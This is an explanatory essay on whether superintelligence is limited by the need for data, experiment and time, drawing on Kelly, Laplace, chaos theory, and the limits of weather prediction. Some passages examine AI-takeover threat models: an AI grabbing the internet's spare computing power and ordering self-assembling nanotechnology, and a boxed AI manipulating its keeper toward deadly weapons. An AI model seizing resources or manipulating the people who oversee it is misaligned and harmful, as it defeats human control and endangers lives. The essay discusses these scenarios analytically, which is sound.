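# Limits on What Intelligence Can Achieve Without Experiment and Action

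## What does the claim that intelligence alone is not enough say?

Many writers on artificial intelligence expect that machines will come to think far better than humans and soon afterward transform science, medicine and industry. Some critics accept that such machines may come but doubt the transformation, or at least its speed, because of limits in the world outside the machines. Long forecasts of weather and other unstable systems fail because small errors in the starting data grow. Scientists can also learn much of what they want to know only from physical experiments, which take time.

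Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, gave this complaint its best-known name, "thinkism", in a late 2008 essay of that title on his blog, The Technium. He was arguing against the idea of the "Singularity", a supposed moment when machines that improve themselves push technology ahead faster than people can follow. The writer Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2045, so Kelly imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on the web on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and asked what would happen the next day.

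Kelly's own answer was "not much", but he quotes believers in the Singularity who expect far more. In their scenario, the AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. In a few more hours it solves protein folding for artificial proteins, working out what shape a chain of amino acids will curl into. (AI programs have since become good at this for natural proteins.) It emails rush orders to laboratories that make proteins on demand. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

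Kelly thought the scenario mixed up intelligence and work. He used the word "thinkism" for the assumption behind a remark in one Singularity essay that even humans could probably solve the hard problems if they had hundreds of years to think about them. In a short companion post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he defined it as "the fallacy that problems can be solved by greater intelligence alone".

Kelly argued that nobody will discover how a cell ages by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature, because the literature does not contain the answer. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and no AI could produce a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking over past nuclear experiments. Experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells' metabolism, so they need what Kelly called calendar time,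 meaning years, months, or at least days.

He saw nothing in physics to prevent a machine smarter than humans and thought one might well appear before 2045. He expected it to speed up science and to ask questions that no human would ask, and denied only that the results would be instant.

Kelly restated the case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) and added that a simulation runs faster than the thing it imitates only by leaving something out. In *Think Twice* (2013), a blogger had already replied to the original essay, arguing that a better mind needs less information to reach a conclusion, and could choose more useful experiments and run them faster, more efficiently and in parallel.

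### Intelligence and superintelligence

Part of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Kelly lists imagination, intuition and perseverance, along with data and experience, among the things that intelligence must be combined with to be useful. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) used the word for the whole range of cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. A machine that was superintelligent in Bostrom's sense would therefore have several of the ingredients that Kelly thinks are missing, but it would still need the data and the time.

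Intelligence here means the ability to draw conclusions and choose actions well from given information. It does not include the information, the tools or the time, so a chemist locked out of the laboratory is no less intelligent. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans, and organised groups of them, in almost all cognitive work, but still obeys physical law. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, went further for the sake of argument and imagined a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, memory and computing power. Any limit on that system would also apply to any less intelligent system.

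*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the book's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that are beyond other animals.

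Kelly's objection applies more strongly to some of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence than to others. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human's would experience a thirty-day wait for a cell culture as about 82 years, so calendar time would be almost its whole problem. A collective superintelligence could start a thousand different cultures at once, though each would still take thirty days. A quality superintelligence might see that it needed only one culture, or that the answer was already in an old result. Bostrom also thinks each form could eventually build the others, so in the long run all of them could achieve the same things.

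The underlying disagreement is about what holds civilisation back. Bostrom wrote that human brain power is arguably civilisation's "chief rate-limiting factor", while Kelly wrote that thinking is only part of science, and maybe a small part.

### Laplace's all-knowing intelligence

Critics often contrast their view with a much older one. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, in English 1902), Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything that exists at one instant, and that was vast enough to analyse all these data. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace wrote that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's orbit, and that the two look different only because of our ignorance.

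Laplace's imagined intelligence needs a complete inventory of the universe as well as the ability to think, and he does not explain how it got that inventory. He also thought that the human mind, even at its best in astronomy, would always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence.

Heninger and Johnson trace a common modern expectation back to Laplace. If the world is as predictable as he thought, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to use that predictability to excel at anything. They answer that nobody can measure the state of the world exactly. Every instrument has finite precision, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out perfect measurement at the scale of atoms, and in a chaotic system even errors that small eventually spoil the forecast.

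### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Laplace thought of probability as a measure of what a person does and does not know, and he illustrated this with three urns. Of urns A, B and C, one holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. Someone who knows nothing more gives a ball from urn C one chance in three of being black. If she learns that A holds white balls, the chance becomes one in two. If she also learns this about B, it becomes a certainty, although the urns have not changed.

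*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares uncertainty about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail with uncertainty about whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails. A person who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. A dictionary can settle the meaning of the word, so that uncertainty is reducible (or "epistemic", from the Greek for knowledge). The coin toss is the paper's standard case of irreducible uncertainty (or "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice), which no further information can remove, "except Laplace's demon", the usual nickname for Laplace's intelligence.

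That exception is bigger than it looks, because a fast camera can do a little of what the demon does. The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper, and according to TPR's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), he found that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands the same way. The randomness comes from people tossing coins sloppily.

Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, describe the underlying mechanics, which Joseph Keller worked out in 1986 for an idealised thin coin that spins end over end, meets no air resistance and does not bounce. Suppose the coin starts heads up with upward speed *u* and spin *ω*, and let *g* be the acceleration of gravity. It stays in the air for a time 2*u*/*g*, so it turns through an angle of 2*uω*/*g* before it lands. It shows heads if that angle falls within a quarter turn of a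 whole number of turns, and tails otherwise. The boundaries between heads and tails therefore lie at

*ω* = (2*n* ± ½) · π*g* / 2*u*, for *n* = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

A coin that leaves the thumb at 2.45 metres per second spends half a second in the air. At 20 turns per second it completes ten turns and lands heads, and at 20.6 it completes 10.3 and lands tails. Before the toss, no one can do better than even odds. A camera that measures the speed and spin just after launch, each to within one per cent, can miscount the turns by at most about a fifth of a turn, which is accurate enough to predict this toss while the coin is still rising. If the coin is to make forty turns, the same camera may be wrong by four fifths of a turn, which is too imprecise to predict the result. So the same uncertainty is reducible or irreducible depending on the instrument. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond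 Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the same example to make the general point that the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty has a clear meaning only relative to some model of the situation.

A brilliant person without the camera still has even odds. She could derive Keller's formula in her head, but she would have no measurements to put into it.

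Gamblers have made money by predicting roughly where a roulette ball will land. A European wheel has 37 pockets and pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so a random bet loses 2.7 per cent on average. But casinos traditionally accept bets for some time after the ball is in motion. In *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, Small and Tse (2012) used that interval to time the ball and the wheel and calculate roughly where the ball would come down. On a casino-grade wheel, their method gave an expected return of at least 18 per cent. It did not predict the exact pocket, because the ball also strikes metal deflectors and bounces over the ridges between pockets, and simple timing does not fully capture these effects.

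The kind of information matters as well as the amount, as Young (2026) proved with a very small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The example amounts to a box with two buttons. The left button lights a red or a green lamp at random. The right button always lights the same colour, which a hidden switch inside the box decides. Someone who wants to know what the right button does can press the left one a million times and still have one full bit of uncertainty. A single press of the right button removes it. Young concludes that "reducible" describes an uncertainty together with a way of gathering data, and divides reducible uncertainty into the kind that more of the same data would remove and the kind that only data from a different source would remove. Running Kelly's collider is like pressing the right button, while reading more papers about old experiments may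 be like pressing the left one again.

### What a problem may need besides thought

Information is one of four things that a problem may demand in addition to intelligence. The others are computation, serial time and the power to act. (Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has drawn up a similar list of limiting factors.)

A host planning dinner for a stranger cannot work out by reasoning alone whether the guest is allergic to nuts, but she can find out by phoning. The amount of information needed to solve a problem depends partly on who is solving it. *Think Twice* relies heavily on this point, citing a study in which half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to specify. Better minds might similarly learn from scientific data that look far too thin to people, but they would still need some data.

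Computation is the amount of calculation needed to get from the data to the answer. A delivery driver looking for the shortest round trip through thirty addresses knows every distance she needs, but the number of possible trips is about 4 followed by thirty zeros. A clever method lets her skip checking most of them, so intelligence can replace much of the computation, though seldom all of it.

Serial time is the time taken by steps that have to follow one another. Dough must rise before it bakes, so ten bakers can make more loaves than one baker but can't finish a loaf any sooner. Similarly, *Think Twice* describes laboratory robots that test 1,536 compounds at once. Such robots let a company get through its stock of compounds much faster, but each reaction still takes just as long.

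A passenger who sees that the driver is about to take the wrong exit lacks the power to act. She has the information, has worked out the answer and has time to spare, but she isn't steering the car.

Real problems usually need several of these at once. A particle physicist lacks information that she can get only by acting, in her case by building an enormous machine. A researcher on ageing lacks information that she can get only through serial time. Even the two-day nanotechnology story involves laboratories and a courier as well as thought, but its tellers assumed that a few hours of thinking could replace all the trial and error that would normally come before the order.

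Success sometimes depends almost entirely on things other than intelligence. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, intelligence gives no advantage against an opponent who plays at random. *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes a robot that still wins every round. A high-speed camera tracks the human hand as it takes shape, and the robot's hand forms the winning gesture in 20 milliseconds, compared with about 60 for a person, according to IBTimes UK's *Janken robot*.

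### Three readings of the claim

"Intelligence alone is not enough" can mean that some results are beyond any intelligence, however long it works. It can mean that progress would be slower than thinking speed suggests, because experiments and other steps that must happen in sequence limit its pace. Or it can mean that a much more intelligent agent would gain little advantage over its rivals. People easily confuse these claims, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

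Without experiment and action, intelligence can predict roulette only up to a limit. A player who times the ball cannot name the pocket every time, but her forecast takes seconds and turns the 2.7 per cent loss that the other players face into an 18 per cent gain.

Apple breeding is slow even for an intelligent breeder. A seedling takes years to bear fruit, so a breeder who chooses her crosses brilliantly waits as long for the first taste as one who chooses them badly. But no known law stops apples from getting better, and when the wait is over, the skilled breeder has a variety that her competitors cannot match for years.

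Intelligence alone can give only a small advantage, as with a cook who invents a better dish every week. She invents quickly and shows no sign of running out of ideas, but her competitors taste each dish and have it on their own menus by the weekend, so her talent keeps her only a few days ahead.

The readings can also be true together. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, so a superintelligence could hardly play better and would find few people to beat. Heninger and Johnson contrast such easy games with tasks that have a "low ceiling", which are so hard that even a superintelligence could not do them well, and they count some predictions about the human brain among these. They claim low ceilings only in some domains, and expect plenty of room to outperform humans in many others. They also tentatively conclude that if nobody can predict how a person will respond in some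 circumstances, a superintelligence will find that person harder to manipulate.

Kelly's 2008 essay is mostly about pace. In 2017 he raised the further possibility that intelligence has a limit and that humans may already be close to it. A limit on how intelligent anything can become is a separate matter from what a very intelligent thing could achieve.

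## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

Laplace's imagined intelligence could predict the future because it knew the present perfectly. Physicists long assumed that someone who knew only roughly where things were now could still work out roughly where they would be later. This was true for planets and comets. According to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, a series of discoveries undermined this assumption, starting in the nineteenth century and culminating in a 1963 paper by the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz.

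In a chaotic system, a small difference in the starting state grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Even without any randomness, a forecaster who knows the governing equations exactly can still fail, because the error in her starting data eventually becomes as large as whatever she wanted to predict.

### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is off by a small amount *d*. After a time *t* the error has grown to about

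*d* · e^(*Lt*)

where *L* is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow in that system. If *D* is the largest error she can put up with, her forecast stays useful until *d* · e^(*Lt*) reaches *D*. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/*L*) · ln(*D*/*d*)

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. A clock that gains one second a day is a minute wrong after 60 days, and a clock ten times better is a minute wrong after 600. In a chaotic system, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time, however long the horizon already was. If errors double every day, measuring ten times better adds about 3.3 days, and measuring a thousand times better adds about ten. Adding another ten days requires measuring a thousand times better again. Heninger and Johnson call these gains "logarithmic returns".

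The horizon depends much more on how fast errors grow. An error grows about 2.7-fold in the time 1/*L*, called the system's Lyapunov time. The slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years, according to *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Chaos that slow doesn't limit forecasts over a human lifetime.

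### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) calculated the prediction horizon for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, stand at the corners of a triangle, with a gap *s* of 5 centimetres between each pair. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball never loses speed. The player wants the ball to bounce among the disks for as long as possible.

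Imagine two paths that the ball might take, running side by side a tiny distance *d* apart toward the same disk. Because the disk is curved, the two paths strike it at slightly different angles. A ball that arrives a distance *b* off-centre meets the surface at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ, so a difference of *d* in the distance makes a difference of at least *d*/*R* in the angle. The bounce doubles this difference, and the paths leave the disk with an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* between them. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least

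*s* · 2*d*/*R* = 5*d*

apart. Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more.

An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre across. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5¹², or about 244 million, so it grows to 2.4 centimetres. If two balls started an atom's width apart, one could now hit the next disk dead centre while the other missed it. The table gives the number of bounces before different starting errors reach 2 centimetres, with each starting error a thousand times smaller than the one above.

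| Starting error | Bounces |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetre | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometre | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 11.9 |
| a thousandth of an atom | 16.2 |

A thousandfold improvement buys about four more bounces each time.

Heninger puts the final limit on precision at the width of an atom, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing a position more precisely makes the velocity less certain. For something as heavy as a pinball, the principle allows much more precision than that. For an 80-gram ball that takes a twentieth of a second to cross the gap, the limit is around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom, and a player with that precision would get about 22 bounces. Twelve is still a fair ceiling in practice, because heat would shake the disks by much more than 10⁻¹⁷ metres and nobody can polish a disk smoother than its own atoms. Even without those obstacles,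 making the starting error ten million times smaller would add only about ten bounces.

Real pinball is harder to predict than this version, but experts still score well, mostly by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the board.

### When the smallest errors grow fastest

In the pinball formula, better measurement always lets us predict further ahead. The same is true of Lorenz's 1963 model, a set of three simple equations, in which a forecaster could predict as far ahead as she liked by making her initial error small enough. The climate physicist Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that Lorenz reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 1969, and that the phrase "butterfly effect" properly refers to that later result.

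Weather consists of motions of many sizes. Forecast errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system, which may be a thousand kilometres wide, double in about three days. Errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside it faster still. The small errors then spread to the larger motions.

Palmer illustrates the consequence with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and predicts storms seven days ahead. The observations are perfect, so the only error comes from motions too small for the boxes to capture. Halving the width of the boxes captures more of them, but the errors that remain, being smaller, grow twice as fast. The improvement therefore buys three and a half more days instead of seven. The next halving buys half as much again, and an endless series of halvings gives

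7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Lorenz wrote in the abstract of his 1969 paper that the range of prediction for certain fluids with many scales of motion "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error", so the limit applies unless the error is exactly zero.

The series adds up to a finite number only if errors grow sufficiently faster in smaller eddies, which depends on how the fluid's energy is spread among eddies of different sizes. In the turbulence that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov described, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 63 per cent of the time. Each halving then adds less forecast time than the last, and the total is 2.7 times the first term. If the energy falls off more steeply toward small sizes, large and small eddies can turn over at the same pace. Each halving then adds as much time as the one before, and there is no limit to how far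 ahead the system can be predicted. The real atmosphere has both patterns. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, put the change at about 400 kilometres, with the steep pattern above that size and Kolmogorov's below it.

Critics objected that Lorenz had combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy pattern from another kind of flow. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* treats each kind consistently and finds that predictability is unlimited in two-dimensional flow but limited in the other kind. Lorenz's conclusion therefore holds for the kind of flow he had in mind. According to *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001), interactions among many eddies can even make the largest motions in two-dimensional flow easier to predict.

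When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern real fluids, have a finite prediction horizon. The evidence for one came from weather models and past forecasts. According to *The real butterfly effect* (2014), that evidence covers disturbances that are small compared with a weather system but large compared with the tiny whirls that friction wipes out, and the effect occurs only in some states of the atmosphere. An actual butterfly is probably too small to matter. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today replying to Palmer, explains that friction between molecules damps disturbances of that size.

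### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Chaos theory implies that forecasts will lose accuracy over time, but it does not give the rate (Lorenz 1975). Researchers usually estimate the rate by running a weather model from two nearly identical starting states and measuring how quickly the runs drift apart (Lorenz 1982).

The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model doubled every five days and extrapolated from there. The later estimates they list are mostly a little longer. Cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Forecasts from detailed models with almost perfect starting data stay useful for about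 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics. The average of many slightly different forecasts keeps some skill for about 23 days.

Heninger and Johnson give a shorter limit of about ten days, after which they say simulations become useless, and AI Impacts calls any longer forecast impossible. Ten days is closer to the current limit of forecasting than to the ultimate one.

Selz and Craig published the most direct recent test in 2026. They took the typical errors in a forecasting centre's starting data, shrank them in steps down to a thousandth of their usual size, and at each step ran a physics-based model called ICON for 45 simulated days. Shrinking the errors to a tenth lengthened the forecast by as much as the horizon formula predicts. Below a tenth, each reduction added less time, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, as Lorenz's 1969 argument would suggest. Selz and Craig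 counted a forecast as useless once the spread between runs reached a quarter of its maximum. They acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary, and a higher one would give a longer horizon.

They also ran a much finer version of ICON for three days to see how tiny errors grow. The runs started with a thousandth of the usual error, and the energy of the differences between them rose about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. After two days it was doubling only about once a day, as the larger errors in everyday forecasts do from the start.

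So better data would still help forecasters, whose starting errors are about ten times too large for the butterfly effect to dominate. Consistent with this, Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts have improved roughly linearly. They guess that exponentially growing computer power has been working against an exponentially harder problem. Some gains have been quick. ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, reports that its forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a see-saw in air pressure that shapes European winters, were skilful up to about 9 days ahead in 2003 and about 13 days ahead in 2013.

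### Weather forecasts by machine learning

A machine-learning weather model is a neural network trained on about forty years of past weather to turn one global weather map into the map for some hours later, without solving the equations of physics. It forecasts further ahead by repeating this step on its own output. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report that such models beat the best physics-based ones at forecasts up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

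Theory had given little reason to expect this. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, recall an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would need 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for an old weather map closely matching today's. A neural network instead learns general rules, and can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm in another. The estimate was a limit on only one way of using the data, which is a reason for caution about other limits inferred from how people currently solve a problem.

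Vonich and Hakim used one of these models, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. They chose 732 starting times in 2020 and adjusted the starting data of each forecast until it matched the recorded weather as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary errors in such data. Errors at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times they tuned the forecasts over 32 days, and these stayed useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days. If small errors made every forecast useless within two weeks, no starting state should have worked this well. Vonich and Hakim inferred that large weather patterns are predictable for at least a month, and that errors in small eddies may affect them only weakly.

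Vonich and Hakim found those starting states with hindsight and did not claim that a forecaster could find them in time. The adjustments might have made up for faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the data. To check, they gave the same starting states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. At four days its errors fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim reported the reverse experiment in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again with hindsight. Over ten days this cut errors by 76 per cent, against 79 per cent for adjusting the data and 80 per cent for adjusting both. A wrong model and wrong data could therefore explain the same failed forecast almost equally well. Correcting the model separately for each day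 cut errors by 87 per cent, but with so much freedom the model may simply have been fitting the answer. Vonich and Hakim now say that this "raises uncertainty" about whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

They also used Pangu-Weather as a check. A change to the starting data counted only if it improved both models' forecasts, and any other improvement went into the correction to GraphCast. The adjusted data then cut GraphCast's errors by 31 per cent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent, compared with 79 and 14 per cent without the check. Some of the original gain therefore probably came from better starting data, but much less than the 86 per cent suggests. The check could still have missed faults that the two models share.

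Selz and Craig raise a more basic doubt, that AI models may be unsuitable for measuring this limit. They gave six of them the same tiny errors that they gave ICON, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as if smaller starting errors would extend the forecast indefinitely. In others the forecast range did level off, at 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases, but only because of numerical noise. In two of the models, this noise disappeared completely when they ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. Chen and colleagues tested four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones as they should, but the models struggled to reproduce the errors' rapid initial growth.

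Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the AI models are both accurate and free of the butterfly effect because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. A network can learn the average influence of those motions on large weather systems without inheriting the errors they would feed into a forecast. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Run on its own, the 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version for 2.0. With shorter steps, tiny errors also began to grow much as they do in a physics model. Part of the lost range may come from the 1-hour version taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds an error. But the same pattern appeared in a small artificial system whose training data the researchers could control completely. Networks trained on every detail of that system behaved more like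 it, but forecast its large-scale motion about seven times worse.

AI models have therefore improved forecasts within the old limit, and the evidence that they can go far past it is weaker than it looked in 2025. The best estimate of how far ahead day-to-day weather can be predicted is still two weeks plus a few days.

### What stays predictable

No one can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day three months from now, but we can predict that July will be warmer than January. *Living with the butterfly effect* defines a "forecast skill horizon" as the time after which a set of forecasts does no better than the range of weather usual for the season. This horizon is longer than two weeks, and it lengthens as the forecast covers larger areas and longer periods, because averaging cancels many small errors and some influences on the weather, such as ocean temperatures, change slowly.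 By 2015 ECMWF could predict the monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, months ahead.

Forecasters call the range between two weeks and two months ahead the "predictability desert". Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, argue that AI models do badly there because they are trained to reproduce fine detail that nobody can predict. They built a model that forecasts only the slowly changing part of the weather. It matched ECMWF's physics-based forecasts overall and beat them on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) describes a similar gain for the oscillation, a slow pattern that crosses the tropics and influences hurricanes and heatwaves. An AI program that corrects existing forecasts added two to eight days of useful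 warning. Both gains came from forecasting something that changes more slowly than the daily weather.

Forecasters can also estimate how predictable the weather will be. They typically run about fifty forecasts from slightly different starting states. The more the forecasts diverge, the less predictable the weather is. Palmer describes how relief agencies now use the resulting probabilities. They choose a threshold in advance and send food and medicine when the probability of a disaster passes it, instead of waiting for the disaster to strike as they once did.

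According to Heninger and Johnson, the statistics of simple chaotic systems remain predictable even when individual events are not. A pinball player cannot predict where her ball will be after twenty bounces, but by launching a thousand balls she can learn what share will last five bounces. Heninger and Johnson describe two situations in which even the statistics are unpredictable. In the first, the system can settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on how it starts. If the ball leaves the disks and falls into either a left or a right tray, where it rattles around for good, its average position depends on which tray it fell into, and chaotic bounces determined that. In the second, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, as they would if someone kept moving the disks according to where earlier balls had landed. Some patterns survive even then, such as how energy spreads among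 eddies of different sizes in a fluid. A superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, but it could not recover the detail that chaos has destroyed.

Even where the statistics are predictable, getting them right takes work. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year. Some became numerically unstable, some drifted from a realistic climate, and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

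Heninger and Johnson conclude that proving a system is chaotic also proves that it offers diminishing returns to intelligence. They are right about detailed forecasts beyond the prediction horizon, which no amount of thought can make possible. Their case is weaker within the horizon, because better methods can get more out of the same observations. AI weather models did so within a few years, in a field where physicists had been improving their forecasts for half a century. A better forecaster may also notice which slower-changing quantities are worth forecasting.

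### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson are most interested in chaos in the human brain. AI Impacts reports that single neurons, small networks of neurons and the networks in sense organs can all behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. The Lyapunov time of this chaos is typically less than a second. The evidence about the whole brain is much weaker. Electrical recordings from the scalp look unpredictable, but researchers find it hard to tell whether this is chaos or noise, except in unusual cases such as epileptic seizures.

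AI Impacts infers that, wherever a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. That treats the Lyapunov time as if it were the prediction horizon. By the horizon formula, a copy accurate to one part in a million would match the original for about 14 Lyapunov times, which could be several seconds. That is still far too short to predict what a person will do next week.

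Predicting behaviour is much easier than matching a brain neuron by neuron, though. A woman asked her name on two different days gives the same answer, even if her individual neurons behave differently each time. AI Impacts offers several reasons why people are often predictable in spite of the chaos. The relevant part of the brain may not be chaotic at the time, or its chaos may have steady statistics. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, because human brains are built alike. Whether a brain's statistics hold steady is unknown, and AI Impacts makes no strong claim about it.

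The same uncertainty affects plans to simulate a whole brain. A simulation has to leave out details below some scale, so it needs a scale below which they average out. If neurons amplify tiny differences among their proteins, and proteins amplify differences among their atoms, there may be no such scale. Estimates of the computing power needed range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second, mainly because nobody knows how much detail matters. AI Impacts thinks it plausible that a simulation would need to include quantum mechanics, but says practically all neuroscientists disagree. It also suggests that chaos must be useful to brains, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. This is a guess, because chaos could also have survived as a harmless side effect. Even if chaos made a copied brain diverge from the original within seconds, the copy might be just as intelligent.

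The argument is strongest against stories in which a superintelligence plans a long chain of events in advance. In AI Impacts' example, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories building weapons that kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain in advance, because a small uncertainty somewhere along it would grow until the rest of the plan was worthless. AI Impacts admits that few people's worries rest on this story. An AI that could watch what happened and adjust its plan would not need to foresee the whole chain.

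Ordinary persuasion needs much less foresight, since an advertiser can profit without knowing how any one customer will respond. AI Impacts thinks there is plausibly a fairly low ceiling on how well any human or machine can manipulate people. It proposed checking this against the most effective brainwashing humans have achieved, but had not yet done so in 2023.

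## Can a system be controlled without being predicted?

In his pinball essay, Heninger calculates that nobody can predict more than about twelve of the ball's bounces among the disks. He concludes that without such predictions, "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". His critics mostly accepted the calculation but disputed the conclusion.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the calculation leaves out the player and follows a ball that is launched and then left alone. A result of 13 bounces, or 1,200, would have been just as uninformative about how many points a person can score. Expert players seldom need to know where the ball will be several bounces from now. They catch it on a flipper, stop it, and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Heninger's essay describes the same technique and says that it makes the game boring.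 Branwen answered that the question was not whether a very intelligent player would be fun to watch. He added that on many machines, the score was limited only by the counter overflowing or the player needing sleep.

Heninger's limit holds for any intelligence if the player can touch the ball only at launch. Branwen is right about real pinball, where the flippers let the player act on a new forecast when the old one is no longer accurate. Chaos therefore limits an agent less when the agent can intervene more often.

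### Measuring and correcting

Feedback control means steering a system by measuring it repeatedly and correcting it each time. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, divide this process into estimation, decision and actuation. A woman balancing a broom on her palm sees which way it is leaning, decides how to move her hand, and moves it. She looks again before the lean grows too large to correct.

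A machine that could tap the ball at every bounce could do the same on Heninger's board. Suppose its camera locates the ball to within 0.1 millimetre. Errors grow at least fivefold per bounce, so the ball may be half a millimetre from its predicted position after one bounce and more than six centimetres away after four. If the machine measures the ball's position again after every bounce and taps it back toward its planned path, the error stays at about half a millimetre. The machine can continue for a thousand bounces as easily as for twelve, although it never predicts more than one bounce ahead.

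Control still needs prediction, but only as far ahead as the next chance to correct. Branwen argues that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another, so a slow machine needs better forecasts or stronger interventions than a fast one. The robot that always wins at rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because it is fast enough not to need a theory of what its opponent will do.

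A tokamak, the most common type of fusion machine, uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of very hot ionised gas, or plasma. The plasma is turbulent, and nobody forecasts the paths of its eddies. Most modern tokamaks stretch the ring vertically, which improves performance but makes its position unstable. If the ring drifts slightly upward, the magnetic forces push it further up, and without correction it would hit the wall in a small fraction of a second. Sensors around the vessel detect the drift, and a computer adjusts the currents in the magnets, in some machines thousands of times a second. The computer controls the ring's position and shape and ignores almost everything else about the plasma, including the turbulence, which continues to carry heat out.

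Sometimes even the measuring is unnecessary. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down falls over at the slightest disturbance, but if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough, it stays upright and swings back when someone nudges it. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained why in 1951. For a light rod of length *l* with a weight at its tip, whose pivot moves a distance *a* either way at angular frequency *ω*, the pendulum stands up if

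*aω* > √(2*gl*)

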